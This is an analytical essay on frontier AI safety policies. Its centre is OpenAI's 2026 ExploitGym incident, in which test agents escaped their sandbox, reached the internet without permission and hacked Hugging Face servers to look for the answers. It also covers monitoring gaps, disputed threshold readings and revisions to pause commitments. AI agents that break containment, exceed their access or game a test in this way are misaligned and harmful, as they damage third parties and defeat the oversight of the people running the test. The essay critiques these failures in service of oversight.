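In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Agents escaped their closed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

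The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. KQED noted that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

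There had been warnings for weeks. The next table combines Axios's account with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the July response did not learn how much it mattered |
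| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity from a security tool | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service | Security staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI conceded in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in a blog post published the same day that they should have done so.

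The decision on 27 June may look worse now than it did then. Suspicious activity is normal during a test of hacking ability, so an alert is weaker evidence of trouble than usual. For the same reason, a person's impression that something looks wrong is a poor guide during such tests. Engineers who reviewed the space shuttle's seals had a similar difficulty, because they expected damage on every flight.

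In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on one risk assessment at the start of the test, because a long-running task can create new risks as it goes on. He says somebody should reconsider whether the task should continue each time an agent gains a new ability or tool. By that standard, unauthorised internet access was reason enough to pause and reassess the risk.

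OpenAI says it has since clarified which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Responders to the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The burden of proof now falls on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

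### Which safeguards were off, and why

OpenAI has explained the missing protections in several statements, and the reasons are not all equally good.

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. In customers' versions, these safeguards include classifiers that block risky hacking requests and an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions. Leaving off the classifiers makes sense in such a test, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

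OpenAI uses other AI systems to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of trouble. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests.

OpenAI could have turned off the blocking filters and kept the monitors on. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't stop the model from attempting a task, so it should have little effect on the score unless the model behaves differently when monitored. The need to measure maximum ability therefore doesn't explain why the monitors were off.

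OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on large training runs and the everyday internal use of its best models, which it considered the most dangerous workloads. It did not monitor all the other runs in which a model had tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the research model could do.

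OpenAI used a rough guess about the model's abilities to decide how closely to monitor a test of those same abilities. Setting priorities this way is reasonable when monitoring is expensive, but anyone testing a model because they don't know how dangerous it is should assume during the test that it may be very dangerous.

The monitoring rule did not cover the test, so nobody had to waive it. The incident resembles Snook's practical drift in one respect, because staff could follow every procedure while the work became more dangerous. But there is no evidence that a stricter monitoring rule once applied and was gradually weakened. The fault was a failure to update the rule as the models changed, rather than a decision to relax it.

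### What the monitors would have changed

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is for the system running in late August, after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and, for its investigation, tuned monitors to find the kinds of behaviour that had caused the trouble. The monitors available in early July might have done worse.

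Anselm Küsters is more sceptical in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection because finding bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless record in 10,000, a million harmless records will produce 100 false alarms, and staff may start to dismiss them without checking. OpenAI's on-call staff had already let one real alarm pass in June, and an extra alert in July would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

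The evidence for the ordinary product safeguards is stronger, because OpenAI tested them afterwards. It built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it while working on ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on some records from the incident. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, but such a large drop in attacks is unlikely to be due to chance.

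### A fifth more computing power

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors all tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that the monitors need roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored model uses for inference (running the model, as opposed to training it). It says the figure varies a lot by type of work.

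The percentage applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, so The Next Web overstated it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If tests with tools use 5% of a company's inference compute, monitoring all of them would add 1% to the total. Also monitoring training would take considerably more compute, because models attempt enormous numbers of tasks during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI hasn't blamed cost for the gap, but a 20% charge gives every research team a reason to argue that its own project is too safe to need monitoring. Even if each team is right about its own project, the company may end up with a large amount of unmonitored work.

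In response to the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security work. It said these steps came at significant cost and delay. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new measures were part of a wider tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach. Astra's hacking ability was a separate reason to act. But the monitoring requirement covers the kind of test that had gone unwatched, so the breach must have been a large part of the reason for it.

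The European Union's AI Act may have a similar gap. Küsters argues that its reporting rules probably don't cover the incident, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt about the research model. If they are right, a company could let an unreleased model break into another firm's computers without having to report it under those rules. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

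### Chan and Manning's warning

Like OpenAI, Anthropic left protections off during tests. It said in July 2026 that Claude models had hacked three companies while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems before release. OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again.

On 29 September Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington that this was a general problem. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought running models with their cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but did not say which. Gioino (2026) reported the briefing for Fortune on 2 October in *'We can't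 trust them completely'*.

Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among the two men's co-authors on a paper they had just published about AI that speeds up its own development, so the two are hardly hostile outsiders. But Chan's remarks were general, and he didn't say how many models run without protections or how often this leads to harm. The companies' own admissions are better evidence that the gap exists, but they don't show how common it is either, because the tests that companies investigate and report are the ones that went wrong.

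OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors could not have flagged what the agents were doing because they weren't running. A different security tool did raise an alarm in June, but staff let the test go on. Gioino also writes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity, which blurs these two faults. More monitoring would fix the first, but fixing the second requires people who are willing and able to stop a test.

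Chan said that, judging from the recent incidents, the safety evaluations published before a release may not represent how the companies have actually used their models. OpenAI's follow-up test suggests that the software and instructions around a model can make attacks 100 times rarer. If so, reassuring results for the version that customers use are very weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a laboratory with those protections removed. A company would need to test the model in the form its own staff will use, before they start using it.

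## How a rule is interpreted so that a release complies

Even when a company runs every required test on time, it still has to interpret the results and its own rule. Either interpretation can determine whether a release complies.

Most capability thresholds are descriptions in words. A model can reach OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and two experts could easily disagree about whether a particular company's network is reasonably hardened. Test scores don't settle the rating either, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment", including of how trustworthy each test is. That is sensible, since tests can be faulty, but it makes the rating depend on who is judging.

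At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses makes the final judgment. The company's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, though the board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

Vague wording is sometimes unintentional. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people at Anthropic disagreed about what one of its security standards required. Some thought it required preventing even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought the standard was much lower.

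### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long computing tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the rating with three sets of tests. The model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles. It did slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications, scoring 90% against 87%. It did much better at attacking simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor completed eight. No earlier model had passed OpenAI's mark on all three sets.

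OpenAI did not consider this proof, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of real ones. But it could no longer rule out that the model was High, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside security company Irregular, found the model "materially similar" to its predecessors. OpenAI could therefore have defended a lower rating, and it deserves credit for choosing the stricter one.

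The dispute was about what the High rating required. One entry in OpenAI's table of thresholds and safeguards requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to an appendix for examples.

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI did not claim to have met this standard. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but the monitors reviewed activity afterwards and could not prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which it has to show that its protections are sufficient.

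Instead, OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. It wrote in a system card note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

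### Which reading fits the text

In the framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risks, next to the disputed entry. OpenAI warned there that a model with long-range autonomy might undermine the company's control over every other risk if it could bypass restrictions such as monitoring. The disputed entry is under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is required only when the risk beside it is present.

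But the entry's own condition is large-scale internal deployment, not autonomy. The appendix it cites also lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's limits, but it would have had to demonstrate them in a Safeguards Report, which its own reading did not require. The appendix also covers other dangers, so its list does not settle the question, but the stricter reading fits the whole document better.

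Gallagher reports that the AI safety writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, is useful evidence because an outside reader wrote it months before the dispute, when there was no release to argue about. It summarized the rule as saying that High cyber capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, "probably". This matches the critics' interpretation, though with some doubt.

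### Was the model autonomous?

Even under its own reading of the rule, OpenAI needed good grounds for thinking that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this, so it relied on its own experts' judgement and on substitutes, such as a set of tasks that a model completes through a command line.

The other evidence was mixed. Irregular found that the model could not keep its reasoning coherent across the stages of a long attack, which supports OpenAI's case. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still producing new findings after tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside tester, scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage in these tasks, which were short, and the model seldom deceived anyone unprompted. Still,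 Apollo warned that the gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI had relied partly on such an argument.

OpenAI's two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. It wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyber operation from start to finish, and its definition of long-range autonomy gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example. OpenAI could reply that secretly sabotaging a company takes far more steps than breaking into a small simulated network. Even so, it resolved similar uncertainty in opposite ways, assuming that the model had the dangerous hacking ability but lacked the autonomy. OpenAI had already built the safeguards required for the hacking ability, but it did not have those it would have needed if it had assumed the autonomy was present.

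### The complaint in California

The Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

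The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This objection is strong because it holds whichever reading of the rule is right. OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card for the model whose release depended on it, so nobody outside the company could challenge it beforehand.

The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers far too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because violations of precise rules are easier to prove.

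### The argument returns after the Hugging Face breach

The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so his point is strong even under OpenAI's interpretation. But the breach does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" is also open to interpretation, and OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test does not qualify.

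Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had probably reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston acknowledged that the quoted phrase left room for dispute, because the breach might not have involved the most serious kinds of flaw. The other way is to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target, given only a general goal. The breach seems to fit this better, but someone would still have to decide whether the strategy was new and the target hardened.

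OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models behind the breach were Critical. It answered indirectly on 1 September by describing Astra as the first model it was designating Critical, which meant it had not given those models that rating.

With Astra, OpenAI again chose caution when it was uncertain. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached the threshold. By then, treating an uncertain result as a danger meant pausing a significant share of the work on Astra, a greater sacrifice than the High rating had required in February. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

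In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. For the work it covers, the monitoring rule OpenAI announced in August avoids the argument, because it depends on a model's overall capability, so nobody has to decide first whether the model is autonomous.

### xAI's 50% limit

Companies can also dispute a rule with an exact number. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit on MASK, a test that compares what a model appears to believe with what it says under pressure to lie. As Gallagher describes the rule, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

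A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The technology news site The Information treated the release as a breach in Drew's article *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

xAI's defence has some merit, since a test of lying in conversation may reveal little about a model that mostly edits code. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts as an agent. A coding agent that falsely reports that its program passed a safety check could do more damage than a chatbot that lies about a historical date.

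If xAI thought the limit was wrong for coding models, it could have exempted them when it wrote the framework a week earlier, or recorded a waiver and published its reasons. Either way, readers would have known about the exception before they relied on the limit. Because the number was clear, the dispute shifted to which models the limit covered.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this the model's honesty rate, but she also says it fell just below the limit, which makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies.

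A result that close to a limit is weak evidence that a model complies. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by three percentage points in either direction. A company has a reason to run the test again if it scores 51%, but not if it scores 49%. If a model's true rate is exactly 50%, it has roughly an even chance of passing one run, but about a 75% chance of passing at least one of two independent runs. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, but a framework can prevent it by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring the company to report them all.

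### Claude Opus 4.6

Five days after OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card, Anthropic announced its own decision about an uncertain threshold, AI R&D-4, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main dangers from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

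Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on Opus 4.6 together with its decision. Anthropic had therefore examined the risk of sabotage even though it had concluded that the affirmative case was not due, so a mistake in that conclusion was less dangerous. OpenAI had described its monitoring and its plans for GPT-5.3-Codex, but had not produced a Safeguards Report on misalignment.

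A promised report is still weaker protection than a rule the company must satisfy. Anthropic had to judge which models were "clearly" more capable, and a report can describe a risk without showing that the company has reduced it enough. The policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic thought it could still show this for Opus 4.6, but it did not say how subjective the assessment would have to become before it no longer could.

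### Pressure on the people who judge

Two weeks later, Karnofsky published his account of the "enormous" pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. He was writing mainly about two higher thresholds, one for significant help to state weapons programmes and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross both within two years.

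People generally understood the policy to require that, once a model crossed either line, Anthropic could protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Finding that a model had crossed a line could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt similar pressure to declare that Anthropic's safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

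Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for his employer, although it also supported the policy change he was defending. His statement that Anthropic had made no unreasonable decisions is weaker evidence, since he had advised the company on how to carry out the policy. His account also doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged Opus 4.6. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required a written case rather than a pause, so Anthropic had less reason to avoid finding that the model had crossed it.

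Pressure can bias a series of decisions even if each one is reasonable. Suppose a company faces ten borderline cases, and a fair expert would be equally likely to decide each one either way. Any single decision to release is defensible, but if the cases are independent, a fair expert would decide all ten in favour of release only about once in 1,000 times. To detect such a bias, outsiders would need a record of all the borderline cases, including those decided against release.

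Karnofsky's solution was for Anthropic's policy to stop attaching excessive consequences to unwelcome findings, which he expected would make it easier for the company to be honest about risk. This might well improve the assessments, but an honest assessment protects people only if the company still acts on it.

### A threshold met in advance

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The policy described compressing two years of progress into one, and readers had pointed out that this could mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that AI capabilities as a whole were advancing twice as fast. Anthropic said it meant the second.

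That is probably the harder level to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers who work twice as fast do not automatically get twice as much of it. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. It made the clarification in a dated amendment to the policy, whereas OpenAI made its own in the system card for a disputed model.

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The same month, METR, an independent evaluator, said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

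A safety rule is better if it counts expected acceleration, because a company that waits for proof may not have its safeguards ready in time. The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction, since Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause in February and the finding now had much milder consequences for the company. But a company preparing to sell shares may also have been glad to tell investors that its technology was advancing quickly. Because Anthropic relied on what it expected, it could declare the threshold met without conceding that its current models had already doubled the pace of progress.

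## How the written rules are changed

A company that finds a rule unworkable, or merely inconvenient, can rewrite it. Companies have always said that they would. OpenAI called its first framework, archived by AGORA, a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that such frameworks tend to share, a plan to halt development if a model develops dangerous abilities before the protections are ready, and a plan to update the policy. A company can therefore change the conditions under which it has promised to stop.

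The revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the easiest to trace, because the policy is the oldest and Anthropic gives a reason for most of its changes. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and still listed the ninth, version 3.4, as current on 2 December 2026.

### October 2024: from fixed tests to arguments

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it admitted the four shortfalls described earlier: the late tests, the weak elicitation, the substituted autonomy tasks and the missing safety margin. The rewrite went well beyond those four, and the next table shows some of the other changes listed in the policy's changelog.

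| Subject | 2023 rule | 2024 rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous action | A model that reached the threshold needed stronger safeguards | A model that reaches it needs more tests, and Anthropic speeds up its preparations | Abilities at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards |
| Showing that a model is below a threshold | Tests specified in advance | An argument that the model is far enough away | The best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand |
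| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | A set amount, 1% of compute | As much effort as a real attacker might make | Specific methods go out of date |
| Distillation (training a model on another's answers) | Basic security had to protect against it | No such requirement | Models at that security level were not yet dangerous enough |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No threshold | A new threshold | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess the risks |

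The new threshold made the policy stricter, and most of the other changes made it looser. Replacing fixed tests with an argument made it stricter in one way and looser in another. Having to argue that a model is safe demands more of a company than having to run a test and report the score. But an argument depends much more than a test score on who writes and judges it, so the pressure Karnofsky described can influence the result more easily.

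A week later Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If its models were as far from the thresholds as the employee on LessWrong said, the old rules would not have blocked that launch, which makes Anthropic's reasons for changing them easier to believe.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

The next two revisions came at a more awkward time. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Higher levels mean stricter protections.

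Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. With ASL-3 models on the way, the tests for ASL-4 were due, but Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its policy, dated 31 March. It explained that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity. It committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

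The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split the AI research threshold into a lower and a higher one. Anthropic had therefore done part of the work the old promise was meant to ensure, but it gave up the deadline for the tests.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people with access to the company's systems who work for a foreign government. The new footnote extended the exception to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights of its strongest model.

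Anthropic defended the change by looking at the dangers the standard was meant to address. It thought people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through stolen weights. It also thought few employees could steal them. Finally, it thought models that might sabotage AI research would do so inside the company, so theft hardly mattered to that risk.

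The second argument is good. The first is weaker, because a single employee who leaked the weights could give everybody a copy without safeguards. Karnofsky later recalled that staff had disagreed about whether one security standard covered skilled insiders, so the footnote may partly have settled an honest dispute. But Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether its security would have met the old wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it relaxed a standard it could have met or one it was about to miss.

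### February 2026: the promise to pause

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced Anthropic's whole policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic had until then publicly promised not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It would have to pause if it could not build those protections in time. The new version lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

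The 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help prevent it. A footnote in the 2024 version greatly broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would press the US government to regulate.

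According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy used to start from strong protections, which the company could lower if rivals didn't match them. The 2026 version starts from weaker protections, which the company will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to the current policy sets out when rivals' behaviour binds Anthropic. Two of its rules can require a delay, and both concern models past the threshold for automated AI research:

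- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold back until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better protection that it could copy at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime.

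Neither rule requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That situation is quite likely. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an essay by Amodei, which says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Anthropic also removed some narrower requirements. It turned the requirement for security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the industry. Two weeks after its difficult decision about Claude Opus 4.6, it dropped AI R&D-4, the lower of its two AI research thresholds. It no longer promises the affirmative case that crossing this threshold would have required, though its new Risk Reports may include some of the same material. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, and GovAI found no explanation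 for that change.

Anthropic left its existing protections in place and promised not to weaken them. It also took on new duties to inform the public. In each Risk Report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and the reports cover some models that only its own staff use.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. They are not "hard commitments", but the company says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. One goal was to develop a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

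### Smaller revisions since then

Four more versions followed between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 Anthropic made clear that it may still pause when no rule requires it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside review, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic must now tell the public whenever it removes material from a Risk Report. But it can show the complete text to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic said some of the material had become too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but employees who can read the complete text are also the people best placed to object.

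The same version redefined the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Anthropic considers reached when the rate of progress doubles. In its example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI tools doubled the pace of progress in algorithms alone, algorithms would improve ninefold and computing power threefold. The combined gain would be 27-fold, well short of the threshold.

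Anthropic also decided in version 3.4 that a steady overall rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the existing trend may continue, while the threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway acceleration.

That is a sensible thing to look for, but Anthropic has changed the definition three times in under five months and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so the changes did not put it out of reach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the declaration, the model itself had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the declaration was based on expected progress.

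### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the company's own escape clause, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

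The public notice is valuable because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had made an exception. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is weaker than it sounds, because the minimum falls with the least careful company in the industry. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI were at 8, a rival's release of a dangerous model at 3 would let OpenAI drop to 4 and still be more protective. If another rival released one at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. Only OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk would stop it from doing so.

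The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the abilities OpenAI tracks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem, but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old framework's most serious level, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests.

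Other parts of the framework got better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the forum post that later mattered in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, praised the new version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for taking misalignment during internal use seriously. It complained that OpenAI didn't say how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

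In August 2026 OpenAI announced the next rewrite. Axios reported that OpenAI's models were reaching thresholds the company had mostly written in 2023, and The Next Web added that outside organisations would take part in the rewrite. An earlier Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July complicated the announcement. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

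OpenAI rated Astra under the existing framework on 1 September, and on 28 September it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices for training. In the meantime it relied on a document it considered outdated and on stricter measures it had announced in blog posts. Those measures made its work safer, but a company can drop a practice it has only described in a blog post without amending any policy, so outsiders might not find out.

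In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its framework. Its April 2026 revision, described earlier, came after the dispute about Deep Think and was mixed, with a safer baseline but more discretion over when to run a full assessment.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, for which seven reviewers judged companies on 37 indicators, found that commitments to pause had weakened. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But anyone can check the finding against the published policies, and it is plainly correct for Anthropic.

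### The case for rewriting the promise

Anthropic begins its defence of version 3.0 by saying that the old policy pushed its staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards, which the company managed alone at a reasonable cost. It expects the later levels to be different. It cites a RAND report on the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. If a company promises to pause until it has such security, the pause may have no foreseeable end.

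Anthropic had left the protections for its highest levels largely undefined, so instead of rewriting the policy, it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, and nobody could have called that a breach. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and rewriting the policy openly is better than that.

Its main argument is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined risk of about 5.9%. If one pauses and the other two carry on as before, the combined risk drops to about 4%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other two from 2% to more than about 3%. That could happen if the company that paused was a careful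 one whose research and example had been keeping the others' risk down. Anthropic thinks a pause could well leave the world less safe, but it has not shown that the effect is this large.

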